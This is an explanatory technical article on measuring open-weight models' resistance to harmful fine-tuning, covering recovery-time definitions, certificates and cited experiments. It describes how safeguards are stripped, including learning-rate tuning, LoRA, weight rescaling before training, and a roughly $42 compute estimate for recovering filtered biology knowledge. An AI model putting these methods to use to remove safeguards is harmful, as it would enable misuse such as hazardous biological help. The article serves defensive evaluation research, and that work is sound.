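# Attacker compute, data and training steps as the measure of fine-tuning resistance in open-weight models

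## Why protection against retraining has to be stated as a cost

Fine-tuning resistance is how much further training an AI model withstands before it gives harmful help that its developer meant it to withhold. The term applies mainly to open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download, run and change. Researchers measure this resistance in training steps, data, computation or money.

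Open-weight release lets outsiders study a model and run it on their own machines without asking the developer, but it is irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports over 3 million monthly downloads for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. If OpenAI later found a hazard in that model, it would have no reliable way to withdraw the copies.

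### Weights, training steps and safeguards

A language model takes in text as numbers and produces a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. It does this through a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly matrix multiplications. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers in those matrices. Small models in current research have a few billion weights, and the largest have trillions.

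Training changes the weights so that these probabilities fit a set of examples better. The trainer first needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model fits. For $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a wanted output $y_i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_N(\theta)}{N},$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the penalty for the distance between the model's output on $x_i$ and the wanted output $y_i$. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. One training step moves all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

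$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the move. In practice, the trainer computes each gradient on a small sample of the examples, called a batch. The trainer also uses an optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the move for each weight based on earlier gradients.

Fine-tuning depends heavily on the learning rate. If it is too low, the weights barely change. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that many language models fail to learn at rates below $10^{-6}$. If it is too high, each step overshoots and the loss grows until the model produces nonsense.

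In pretraining, developers run this procedure for a very long time on a very large body of text, starting from random weights. Fine-tuning is the same procedure started from weights that already work, usually on far less data. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less compute because the trainer freezes a weight matrix $W$, adds to it the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and trains only $B$ and $A$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and thin matrices of width 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists LoRA among the compute-efficient methods that have made it easier to strip safeguards from a model.

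Developers build safeguards into the weights in two main ways. They can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but this usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to make it comply again. Or they can try to keep the knowledge out, either by filtering dangerous documents from the pretraining data or by "unlearning", a later round of training that degrades the model's answers on a chosen subject. An attacker then has to teach the model that subject. Software that screens inputs and outputs is of little use for open weights, because whoever runs the model can switch it off.

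### The defender acts once

A developer who wants to make harmful fine-tuning difficult has to do all the work before release, because whoever downloads the weights controls every later update to that copy. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a structural asymmetry. The attacker already has the defended weights when choosing the data, objective, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and number of steps.

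A defender can't reliably counter longer attacks by also training for longer, because the defender commits first and the attacker can then pick a larger budget than the defender prepared for. In a survey of fifteen recent defences, Zloczower and colleagues found that each relies on a limited model of the attacker, such as a bounded change to the weights or a short simulated attack, and that nothing enforces the protection once the weights are public.

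The attacker's one constraint is that the model has to remain useful. An attack fails if the model complies with every harmful request but loses its fluency or knowledge. Some developers of defences try to exploit this by arranging the weights so that harmful training ruins the model's general ability. But the attacker still acts after the defender, and can see the damage, go back to the original file and try a different learning rate or mix of data.

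Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can at best make the work sufficiently onerous. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) reports results consistent with this for a defence it introduced, called BECON. In tests against fine-tuning on harmful instructions, BECON held harmfulness down across many attack settings, but harmfulness rose at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and when the attacker made 20 passes over the data. The paper therefore describes BECON as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it, and reports that two older defences end at a similar level of harmfulness under the strongest attacks.

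Methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on new tasks without losing old ones, may look like a way out. The best known is elastic weight consolidation. Suppose that $\theta^*$ are the weights after safety training. Anyone who trains the model further minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2,$$

where $F_i$ estimates how much the old behaviour depends on weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights that matter for refusals become expensive to move, so the refusals tend to survive the new training. The penalty, however, is a term in the trainer's code. The released file does not contain it, and an attacker simply leaves it out, which amounts to setting $\lambda = 0$.

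The same holds for every defence that operates during fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues point out that these methods assume a provider who controls the training, such as a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers. Antibody, one of the fifteen defences in the survey by Zloczower and colleagues, only partly depends on such a provider. Its first stage changes the model before release, and the change remains in the published weights. Its second stage reweights the customer's training examples during fine-tuning, which requires a provider that open-weight models don't have.

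### A ceiling and a floor

A long record of broken defences does not prove that every future defence will break. There is a simpler argument that does not depend on the record. An attacker can always overwrite the downloaded weights with random numbers and train a model from the beginning. Recovery cost is the cost of the cheapest attack available, and starting over is one of the available attacks, so

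$$\text{recovery cost} \le \text{from-scratch cost}.$$

No defence of plain weights, including any not yet invented, can hold against an unlimited budget. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) distinguishes "strong" resistance, which holds for any number of training steps, from "weak" resistance, which holds up to a stated number. Its framework excludes attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch and leaves them to compute governance, meaning controls on access to large amounts of computing power. Rosati and colleagues also exclude these attackers, along with those who have the resources to distill the model, that is, to train a new model on its outputs.

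The ceiling on an attacker's cost is probably lower than the cost of a full training run. The blog post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, which concerns biological misuse, notes that pretraining covers large amounts of data irrelevant to the intended misuse, while an attacker may need only the relevant part. An attacker also doesn't need to start from random weights if another developer has published a comparable model with weaker safeguards. In that case, the ceiling is the cost of attacking the other model.

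The ceiling also falls over time. The post takes as its example Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on DNA sequences at an estimated cost of about $10 million. It uses estimates by the research group Epoch that each year hardware gives about 1.4 times more performance per dollar, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three. At the combined rate of 4.2, training a model like Evo 2 would cost less than $100,000 in about four years. With hardware progress alone, it would cost more than that for over a decade. The post acknowledges that the rate for algorithms is uncertain because much of this progress comes in jumps. At the combined rate, a safeguard would have to cost roughly $700,000 to break on the day of release to keep out an attacker with $10,000 for three years.

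Skill has also been a barrier, since fine-tuning a large model takes some engineering knowledge. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* predicts that this barrier will erode as AI agents take over the engineering, which would leave the cost of the attack as the main obstacle.

A model with no special defence takes very little training to attack. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned an undefended Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, on WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge. The model started at 48% correct and passed 60% after an average of 93 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and after 10 steps at $3 \times 10^{-5}$. In a second experiment, they trained the model on BeaverTails, a dataset that includes harmful requests with compliant answers. It reached their 60% mark for harmful behaviour after 293 steps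 at the lower rate and 40 at the higher. The learning rate alone changed the number of steps by a factor of seven to nine, so a step count is hard to interpret without the attacker's settings.

A defence adds the difference between this floor and the cost of the cheapest attack on the defended model. That difference can be negative. Rosati and colleagues found that their method, which slows training by increasing the curvature of the loss, can speed up attacks that use common optimizers if the defender applies too little of it. A guarantee has to rule this out and specify how far above the floor the cost must lie. That margin is useful only in relation to the budget of the attackers the developer wants to stop.

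### Whether encryption or hardware could forbid training

The argument so far assumes that the attacker can read and change the weights. One objection is that a developer could use cryptography to lock the file and prevent training altogether. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* points to cryptographic methods, which block unauthorized changes to the weights, as a route to strong resistance.

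The simplest lock checks for a valid key before the model answers. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) reject this design in *OML*, which studies how an owner could distribute a model that runs on users' machines but only with the owner's permission. A user who has the whole program can find the check and delete it. Spreading the check through the network's computations makes it harder to remove but gives no provable security. Cheng and colleagues prove that indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for hiding how a program works, could be used to build a suitable lock if it existed for these models, but they treat this as an idealized case.

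Homomorphic encryption offers security proofs that rest on standard assumptions. The user computes on encrypted numbers without seeing the unencrypted values, and only the owner can decrypt the result. Cheng and colleagues say this is often 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. According to Casper and colleagues, existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, hundreds of times fewer than Llama-3.1-8B has.

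Secure hardware is closer to practical use. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip that decrypts the weights internally and does not reveal them to the machine's owner. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) includes a table of AI chips that lists this feature for Nvidia's H100 and H200. Cheng and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic when they call it unsuitable for models with billions of parameters because graphics chips with the feature were not commercially available. The model's owner still has to trust the manufacturer's implementation, including its defences against attacks that infer secrets from a chip's physical behaviour.

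Clifford and colleagues also propose lighter locks, which tie a model to particular chips. One counts the clock cycles that a graphics chip needs to add numbers repeatedly, and uses the count as a key to scramble the stored weights. On another type of chip, the count differs and the model does not work. These locks address theft, for example by a competitor who copies a model from a product to run it elsewhere. They do not cover an adversary with physical access to the authorized hardware, and Clifford and colleagues state that none of them provides security on its own.

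The people an open-weight developer must guard against are among the model's intended users. A developer who wants the public to run the model must either release the weights in readable form or keep them sealed. Anyone with readable weights can train the model, because the numbers that produce an answer are also the numbers needed to compute a gradient. Casper and colleagues do not count sealing the weights, through hardware locking or homomorphic encryption, as open-weight release in the traditional sense, because users cannot independently run the full model. They discuss both methods as possible intermediate stages before full release, and expect them to be useful only in niche applications.

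Even a sealed model's protection has to be stated in terms of the resources an attacker needs to copy it. Cheng and colleagues prove that no scheme of this kind is perfectly secure, because an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorized queries can reconstruct the model from its answers. They also derive how many answers are enough to train a good copy. The number grows with the complexity of the model and with the inverse square of the error the attacker will accept. An owner who wants to prevent copying therefore has to limit how many queries each user may make.

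## How a cost guarantee is defined

A claim about the compute, data or training steps needed to attack published weights has to include a definition of success and the methods the attacker may use. Early definitions focused on success, but more recent ones also specify the methods, because switching methods can change a model's measured resistance by a factor of ten.

### The four immunization conditions

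*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* lists four conditions for a successful defence: resistance, stability, generalization and trainability. In the formulas below, $H(\theta)$ measures how harmful a model's answers are, for instance by their average rating from an automated grader, and $C(\theta, D)$ measures how well the model performs the task in a dataset $D$. Let $\theta_t$ be the defended model after $t$ steps of further training, and $\theta'_t$ the undefended original after $t$ steps.

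Resistance means that training on harmful data does not push the model past a threshold $\phi$, the highest harmfulness that the defender will accept:

$$H(\theta_t) \le \phi.$$

The paper recommends setting $\phi$ at the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. It also mentions a looser threshold, under which the defended model only has to end up less harmful than a successfully attacked undefended model. It describes this as a goal for early research, not a real defence.

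Stability means that the defence itself leaves the model about as useful as it was:

$$C(\theta_0, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx C(\theta'_0, D_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $D_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference set of harmless tasks. Without this condition, resistance would be easy to achieve. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that a defender could simply overwrite the weights with noise, which would resist tampering but leave a useless model. Smaller losses occur in practice. The same paper introduced TAR, a defence that trains a model against simulated attacks. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. It scored about 18%, against about 45% for the undefended model. Failure to follow the answer format explained eight points of the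 difference, and wrong answers explained the rest.

Generalization concerns the attacker's data, which the defender never sees. If the defender builds the defence with examples $D_{\text{def}}$, and the attacker trains on harmful examples $D_{\text{att}}$ that share none of them, resistance must still hold:

$$H(\theta_t) \le \phi \ \text{ after training on } D_{\text{att}}, \qquad D_{\text{def}} \cap D_{\text{att}} = \varnothing.$$

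In-domain generalization covers new examples of the same kind of harm, such as a second collection of toxic comments. Cross-domain generalization covers different kinds of harm and is harder. For example, a defence built on toxic comments would have to withstand training on answers to questions about crime.

Trainability means that harmless fine-tuning still works about as well, and about as fast, as on the original:

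$$C(\theta_{t_1}, D_{\text{ok}}) \approx C(\theta'_{t_2}, D_{\text{ok}}), \qquad |t_1 - t_2| \le \delta,$$

where $D_{\text{ok}}$ is a harmless task and $\delta$ a small tolerance. The paper treats this condition as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune for any purpose also resists harmful fine-tuning. It includes the condition because ordinary users who wanted to train such a model would otherwise have a reason to remove the defence.

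*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses three similar requirements. It includes generalization in resistance by requiring the defence to hold under any feasible way of adapting the model, with data the attacker chooses. This requirement is stronger, but it does not define what is feasible for an attacker, as a budget must.

### Strong and weak resistance

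The formula for resistance does not yet give the number of training steps for which it must hold. That number separates strong from weak resistance:

$$\text{strong:}\quad H(\theta_t) \le \phi \ \text{ for every } t$$

$$\text{weak:}\quad H(\theta_t) \le \phi \ \text{ for every } t \le T$$

Here $T$ is the largest number of steps that the attacker can afford.

The possibility of retraining from scratch rules out strong resistance against anyone who is free to change the weights. A model can still be strongly resistant to one particular training procedure, but this gives little protection. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, describe a model so small that it's possible to check this by hand. It has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and multiplies its input $x$ by $ab$. The input is either $+1$ or $-1$, and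 the forbidden task is to output $x$ itself, so the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2,$$

and its gradient has the components $(ab-1)\,b$ and $(ab-1)\,a$. If the developer releases the model with $a = b = 0$, both components are zero. Gradient descent never moves the weights, however many steps the attacker takes.

Now suppose the developer releases the model with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. It still outputs zero for every input, but the gradient for $a$ is $-1$. One step with a learning rate of 1 gives $a = 1$, and the model then performs the forbidden task perfectly. An attacker who downloads the first version can turn it into the second by overwriting one number.

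The argument from retraining does not rule out weak resistance if $T$ is smaller than the number of steps needed to train a comparable model from scratch. Later definitions mostly keep only weak resistance. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, define the defender's aim as maximizing the minimum number of training steps that a successful attack needs. They consider a defence viable if that number of steps requires more time or computing power than the attacker has.

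### Recovery time and the attack family

If a model is weakly resistant up to $T$ steps, an attack on it needs more than $T$ steps. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues turn the number of steps an attack needs into a defined quantity. They first fix an attack $A$ by specifying which weights the attacker trains, the optimizer, the rule for the learning rate, and how the attacker draws batches from a given dataset. The recovery time of that attack on released weights $\theta$ is then

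$$\tau(\theta; A) = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the attacker's dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness in the attack, such as the order of the examples. The attack succeeds when the average loss falls to $\epsilon$, because a low loss means the model gives the harmful answers in the dataset. If the average loss never falls that far, the recovery time is infinite.

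A real attacker can choose between many attacks. The table shows three of them on the same model, with invented numbers.

| Attack | Recovery time | Fastest attack so far |
|---|---|---|
| A: all weights, low learning rate | 4,000 steps | 4,000 steps |
| B: all weights, high learning rate | 500 steps | 500 steps |
| C: LoRA | 900 steps | 500 steps |

A guarantee for the family of all three attacks cannot exceed 500 steps, because an attacker who may use any of them will use B. Suppose that a researcher then finds a fourth attack. If it takes 60 steps, the guarantee for the enlarged family falls to 60. If it takes 10,000 steps, the guarantee stays at 500, since B is still available. In symbols, the recovery time of a family $\mathfrak{A}$ is

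$$\tau(\theta; \mathfrak{A}) = \min_{A \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau(\theta; A),$$

and a minimum can't rise when the set grows.

An average can. The mean recovery time of the three attacks is 1,800 steps, and adding the 10,000-step attack raises it to 3,850, although the attacker has lost nothing. (Strictly, the definition takes an infimum, which also covers infinite families with no single fastest member.)

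Published results still include averages. Tamirisa and colleagues report TAR's resistance as the model's error on questions about hazardous knowledge, averaged over up to 26 attacks. They included attacks that had broken intermediate versions of the defence, so the set is not filled out with easy cases, but the average still hides the worst result. Hossain and colleagues report the worst case separately and use the average over malicious attacks to indicate how robust a model is across attacks and how much searching an attacker might need.

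Measurements by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues show how much TAR's measured resistance depends on the choice of attack. They retrained a TAR-defended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WMDP-bio. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the model answered only 31% of the questions correctly after 510 steps. At $5 \times 10^{-6}$ the attack took 126 steps on average, and at $10^{-5}$ it took 66. The run at the lowest rate therefore shows only that TAR withstands 510 steps at that rate. A tester also cannot find the fastest attack simply by raising the learning rate, because against NPO-SAM, an unlearning method in the same comparison, the attack took 43 steps at $10^{-5}$ and 63 at $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

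Testing more attacks from a family can only lower the estimate of its recovery time, which is the time its fastest attack takes. If the family is a short list, a tester can run every attack and find the fastest. But a family that allows every learning rate between two values has infinitely many attacks, so the fastest one found so far gives only an upper limit on the recovery time. The defender needs a proof to show that every attack in such a family is slow.

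Rosati, Carbo and colleagues call such a proved lower bound a certificate. It is a number $B$, calculated from some property of the released model, with

$$B \le \tau(\theta; A)$$

for every attack $A$ that it covers. If it covers a single attack, they call it attack-relative. If it holds for every attack in a larger family, it is robust, and $B$ can be no greater than the recovery time of the fastest attack. In the invented example, a certificate of 3,500 steps could be correct for attack A, but no certificate for the family could exceed 500. A certificate of 300 would be valid for the family as well, only less informative than it could be. A certificate of one step is empty, because every attack on a model that starts above the loss threshold takes at least one. The paper argues that a measure of how much harmful information a model retains cannot, by itself, guarantee more than that.

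A cost guarantee needs a lower limit on the number of training steps an attack takes, which is easy to confuse with an upper limit. Many results in optimization theory give upper limits, meaning a number of steps that is enough for training to succeed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove one and note that it does not certify resistance. An attack proven to succeed within 10,000 steps may succeed after ten. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* raises the same objection to a common argument for defences, which shows that an upper limit on the attacker's distance from the best weights for the harmful task shrinks slowly. The actual distance can shrink much faster than the limit.

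### Attacks that ruin the model

An attacker can train so aggressively that the model stops working. This happened in a small demonstration in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, which applied a simple defence to Llama-2-7B-chat, rewarding refusals and penalizing harmful answers, and then attacked the model by training it on questions and answers from BeaverTails. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 5, and the threshold was the original model's score of 1.22. After 75 steps of harmful training the score was back at 1.22, but by step 50 the model had already begun to produce strings of unconnected words.

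This attack failed to produce a model that gives useful help with harmful tasks, which was its purpose. The failure counts in favour of the defence, at least at that learning rate and number of steps. The paper does not treat it as evidence of either strong or weak resistance, because the run was too short and covered too few kinds of attack.

A model of little use can also get a high harmfulness score. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues trained a model with random initial weights on 10,000 BeaverTails examples and no other text. Its answers scored up to 0.86 for harmfulness on an automated classifier, compared with at most 0.74 for the original Llama-2-7B-chat after the same attacks. The researchers attribute the random model's score to imitation of the harmful examples and conclude that such a model is not a useful comparison.

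Hossain and colleagues found a similar effect when they searched for the attack settings that maximized harmfulness without limiting the damage to the model's capabilities. For Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning with the most harmful settings cut the MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Their main results therefore include only attacks that lower the score by no more than a tenth of its original value.

The definition of recovery time can include this requirement:

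$$\tau = \min\{\,t : H(\theta_t) > \phi \ \text{ and } \ C(\theta_t, D_{\text{ref}}) \ge c\,\},$$

where $c$ is the least capability that the attacker needs. Both conditions must hold at the same step, so adding the second can only lengthen the recovery time. A defender who sets $c$ too high will make a defence look better than it is. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a loss of 20% instead of 10%, they found more harmful models. They also acknowledge that retained general capability may not be necessary for every successful attack. Someone who wants help with one dangerous task might accept a model that has become poor at history and law, so the capability test should cover the skills on which the harm depends.

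An attack that ruins the model is also only one failed attempt, and the fastest successful attack in the family still determines the guarantee. A defence can work without ruining the model. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* uses the term "immunization" rather than "self-destruction" partly because some defenders may want the model to keep working after someone trains it on harmful data.

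### What a complete claim must name

An invented example shows what a complete guarantee would look like:

*Take any attack that trains all the weights by gradient descent at a constant learning rate between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, on up to 10,000 question-and-answer pairs of the attacker's choice, with or without rescaling the weights first. It needs at least 5,000 steps, not counting the rescaling, before the model exceeds 60% on unseen questions from WMDP-bio while keeping at least 90% of its MMLU-Pro score. This is true of at least 99% of the models that the defence produces.*

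Each part of this claim affects the number of steps. The harm measure matters even when the only difference is which questions from the same test are scored. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues attacked a 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered documents about biological hazards out of its pretraining data. The researchers trained it on most of the WMDP-bio questions and set 100 aside. In the median run, the model first exceeded 60% accuracy on the training questions at step 150. When the attack ended at step 293, its accuracy on the 100 unseen questions averaged only 45%. The attack therefore succeeded if harm is measured by accuracy on questions whose answers the attacker already had, but not if it is measured by knowledge that carries over to new questions. The threshold can also be relative. Li and colleagues define the attacker's goal as performance similar to what the same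 attack would achieve on the undefended model.

The attack family must list everything the attacker may vary. Li and colleagues group these choices into the harmful data, the adaptation strategy (which includes the learning rate), and the initialization (the weights from which training starts). Defences often train against a simulated attacker with fixed choices on all three, and Li and colleagues found in experiments that changing any one of them can substantially weaken the protection. Casper and colleagues also list attacks that do not use fine-tuning, including pruning, which deletes some of the weights; merging, which combines the weights of several models; and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. A certificate for fine-tuning does not cover these attacks, although any broader guarantee would have to include fine-tuning.

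Data access is part of the family, and a defender may be tempted to count on data being scarce. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* assumes that the attacker already has enough examples to succeed, so a guarantee within its framework does not depend on scarcity. A claim that limits the attacker to 10,000 examples, or to examples like the defender's own, is weaker and needs evidence that the limit is realistic. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need to obtain training data can hinder attackers. An attacker can also alter the data, such as by adding slight noise to a set of images, as Li and colleagues did in some of their tests.

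Preprocessing means changes the attacker makes to the weights before training begins. In a language model, an attention layer determines how much each word draws on the others by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. If the attacker multiplies the query weights by 32 and divides the key weights by 32, the products and the model's outputs stay the same, but the model responds differently to training. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tried this on a small language model, BERT-Tiny, after an unlearning procedure had removed part of its ability to classify news articles. Recovering that ability took 280 training steps without the rescaling and 25 with it, in a comparison that used a single random seed.

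Their definition counts only the training steps after preprocessing, so a guarantee stated in compute or money has to include the preprocessing too, which for this rescaling is one pass over the query and key weights. A similar question is whether to count the search for good settings. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each combination of model and attack, and an attacker who had to do the same would need the compute for all of them. But if someone publishes the best settings, later attackers don't have to repeat the search.

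The last item is how often the bound holds. A defence usually involves random choices, so running it twice gives two different models. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues ask that a certificate based on the training process, rather than the finished weights, specify whether it holds for every model the process could produce, on average, or with a stated probability. The distinction matters because an average of 1,000 steps is consistent with half the models resisting fine-tuning for 1,990 steps and the other half for ten, and the one model a developer releases may resist for only ten.

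The number of steps an attack takes also varies randomly between runs. When Rosati, Zeng and colleagues attacked a model defended with an unlearning method called GradDiff at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, the attack took an average of 223 steps, with a spread of plus or minus 248. Three runs of 80, 80 and 510 steps would give these figures. An attacker with enough compute for several attempts may run them in parallel and stop when the first succeeds.

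## Steps, data, compute and money as units of attack cost

A defence can look stronger or weaker depending on the unit researchers use to measure an attack. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked a model whose pretraining data they had filtered to leave out hazardous biology. The attack took about 10,000 training steps, which is 7.6% as many as pretraining, but it used 0.055% as many tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads).

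### Training steps

Each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so an attacker can't run the steps in parallel. Proofs about training usually follow the weights from one step to the next, so a theorem naturally gives a step count. But the compute per step varies, because the attacker chooses how many examples go into each batch and a larger batch uses more compute.

O'Brien and colleagues list the largest attacks that earlier papers used to draw out hazardous biological knowledge from models with at least 1 billion parameters. Łucki and colleagues trained for up to 3,000 steps on one example at a time, or up to 3,000 examples. Tamirisa and colleagues trained for up to 500 steps in batches of up to 128, or at most 64,000 examples. O'Brien and colleagues' own attack ran for about 10,000 steps in batches of 16, or about 160,000 examples. It used 20 times as many steps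 as Tamirisa and colleagues' longest attack, but only about 2.5 times as many examples.

The learning rate matters as much as the batch size. The undefended Llama model needed 93 steps at one rate and 10 at another. The rate also varies within a run. Trainers often raise it gradually from zero during a warm-up, when each step changes the model little. Zloczower and colleagues spread the warm-up over the first 337 of 3,375 steps, so they note that their early measurements don't show how little training an attacker with a shorter schedule would need.

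### Examples and tokens

Counting examples corrects for batch size, and counting tokens also corrects for the length of the examples. Neither count distinguishes new data from repeated data. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens, but these came from two passes over the same papers, so the attacker needed only about 152 million distinct tokens. Zloczower and colleagues made three passes over 9,000 harmful question-answer pairs, which count as 27,000 examples.

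A second pass over the same data takes as much compute as the first but requires no new text. A claim that a model withstands 300 million tokens may suggest that an attacker would need to collect that many, even if that total counts repeated passes. A guarantee stated in terms of data should give the amount of distinct data and the number of passes separately.

Token counts can also understate compute. Zloczower and colleagues plot harmfulness against the number of tokens in the answers the model learns to produce. This count leaves out the questions, which the model also has to process.

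A count of examples or tokens also doesn't measure how hard the data is to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their model with 24,453 biology papers that the developers of the WMDP benchmark had already selected. O'Brien's team had also used papers from this set to compile the keyword list for their filter, so the attack data closely matched what the filter was meant to remove. Researchers can apply for access to the set, but an attacker without it would have to choose and collect the relevant papers.

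The cost of obtaining training data varies between fields. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of restoring a model's knowledge of viral proteins after filtering, excluding the cost of finding and preparing the protein sequences. They consider this exclusion reasonable because most of the relevant sequences are public, but warn that it may not be for other models and kinds of data.

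### Compute

The usual estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs), $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens processed, including repeats. To produce an output, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working backwards to compute the gradient takes about four more. Two of these carry the error signal back through the layers, and the other two work out how each weight should change.

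The model that O'Brien and colleagues attacked has 6.9 billion parameters, so 305 million tokens of training take

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3.05 \times 10^8) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOPs}.$$

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. In practice it achieves only part of this, for example because it has to wait for data. Maiwald and colleagues assume a utilization of 34%. At that rate, the attack takes

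$$\frac{1.26 \times 10^{19}}{0.34 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14})} \approx 37{,}600 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 10.4 hours on one H100. At $4 an hour, it costs about $42.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the same attack costs about $50. They start from the running time that O'Brien and colleagues reported, 17 hours on two H200 chips, which they assume covers all four attack runs. On that assumption, a run that trains every weight takes close to 10 hours on one chip, and they price the chip at $5 an hour. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so the two estimates agree on computing time and differ mainly in the hourly price.

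The agreement also supports their reading of the running time, which O'Brien and colleagues don't state explicitly. If each run had taken 17 hours on two chips, it would have cost $170.

The formula is approximate and omits the operations that compare tokens in the attention layers. Maiwald and colleagues add a term for these, which would raise the total for this attack by about 8%. In pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 operations per parameter and token instead of six, mainly because they discarded intermediate results to save memory and recomputed them later. By that count, their chips ran at 56% of peak speed. If the attack ran the same way, it would take 8.7 hours. Combining the higher operation count with the 34% utilization would overstate the attack's duration, because the 34% already reflects the time spent on recomputation.

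Measuring compute can also correct a misleading comparison of steps. *Token Buncher* (2025), which proposes a defence against harmful fine-tuning that uses reinforcement learning, notes that attacks in earlier work typically take up to 250 steps when they train every weight and 2,000 to 2,500 with LoRA. But it finds that the LoRA attacks use about as many GPU-hours as its own attacks, and attributes this to LoRA training only 1% to 2% of the parameters. This can be only part of the explanation, because an attacker using LoRA still runs the whole model and carries the error signal back through its layers. LoRA skips only the last two of the six operations for most weights, which saves at most a third of the compute per token. The rest of the difference probably comes from smaller batches, shorter examples or fewer chips.

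The compute for a single run also excludes the search for settings that work. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each model and attack. Running that many for the full 305 million tokens each would raise an attacker's cost from $42 to about $1,700. A careful attacker would stop unpromising runs early and pay less. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, chose for each model the learning rate that needed the fewest steps, and their recovery figures cover only that run. Whether an attack succeeds at all can depend on this search. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues found that none of the unlearning methods they tested could prevent relearning once they had tried enough learning rates.

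### Money

Money is the easiest unit to compare with an attacker's budget, but an attack's dollar cost depends on chip prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in the same week in October, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The attack in the example would cost $29 at the first price and $37 at the second. Prices also fall from year to year, so a claim in dollars should include its date and the number of chip-hours used.

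Computing may be only a small part of a beginner's costs. Maiwald and colleagues note that their $50 estimate assumes a suitable dataset is available, and that some actors may not know how to fine-tune a language model. Hiring an engineer for two days would cost far more than $42. For an attacker who already has the skill and the data, however, computing is most of the cost. A defender who relies on attackers' inexperience should state this as a separate assumption, because the defence does nothing to keep attackers inexperienced.

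### Two ratios for judging a cost

A recovery cost is hard to judge without something to compare it with. One useful comparison is with the cost of attacking the same model without the defence:

$$\text{defence multiplier} = \frac{\text{recovery cost of the defended model}}{\text{recovery cost of the undefended model}}.$$

The cost multiplier of a defence is the cost of attacking the defended model divided by the cost of attacking its undefended counterpart. A multiplier of 1 means the defence adds no cost, and a lower value means it makes the attack cheaper. Differences in chip prices largely cancel out in this ratio. Both costs must use the same threshold for success and the cheapest known attack on each model. Zloczower and colleagues provide part of this comparison by attacking every defended model and its undefended counterpart with identical settings, although the cheapest settings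 for the two may differ.

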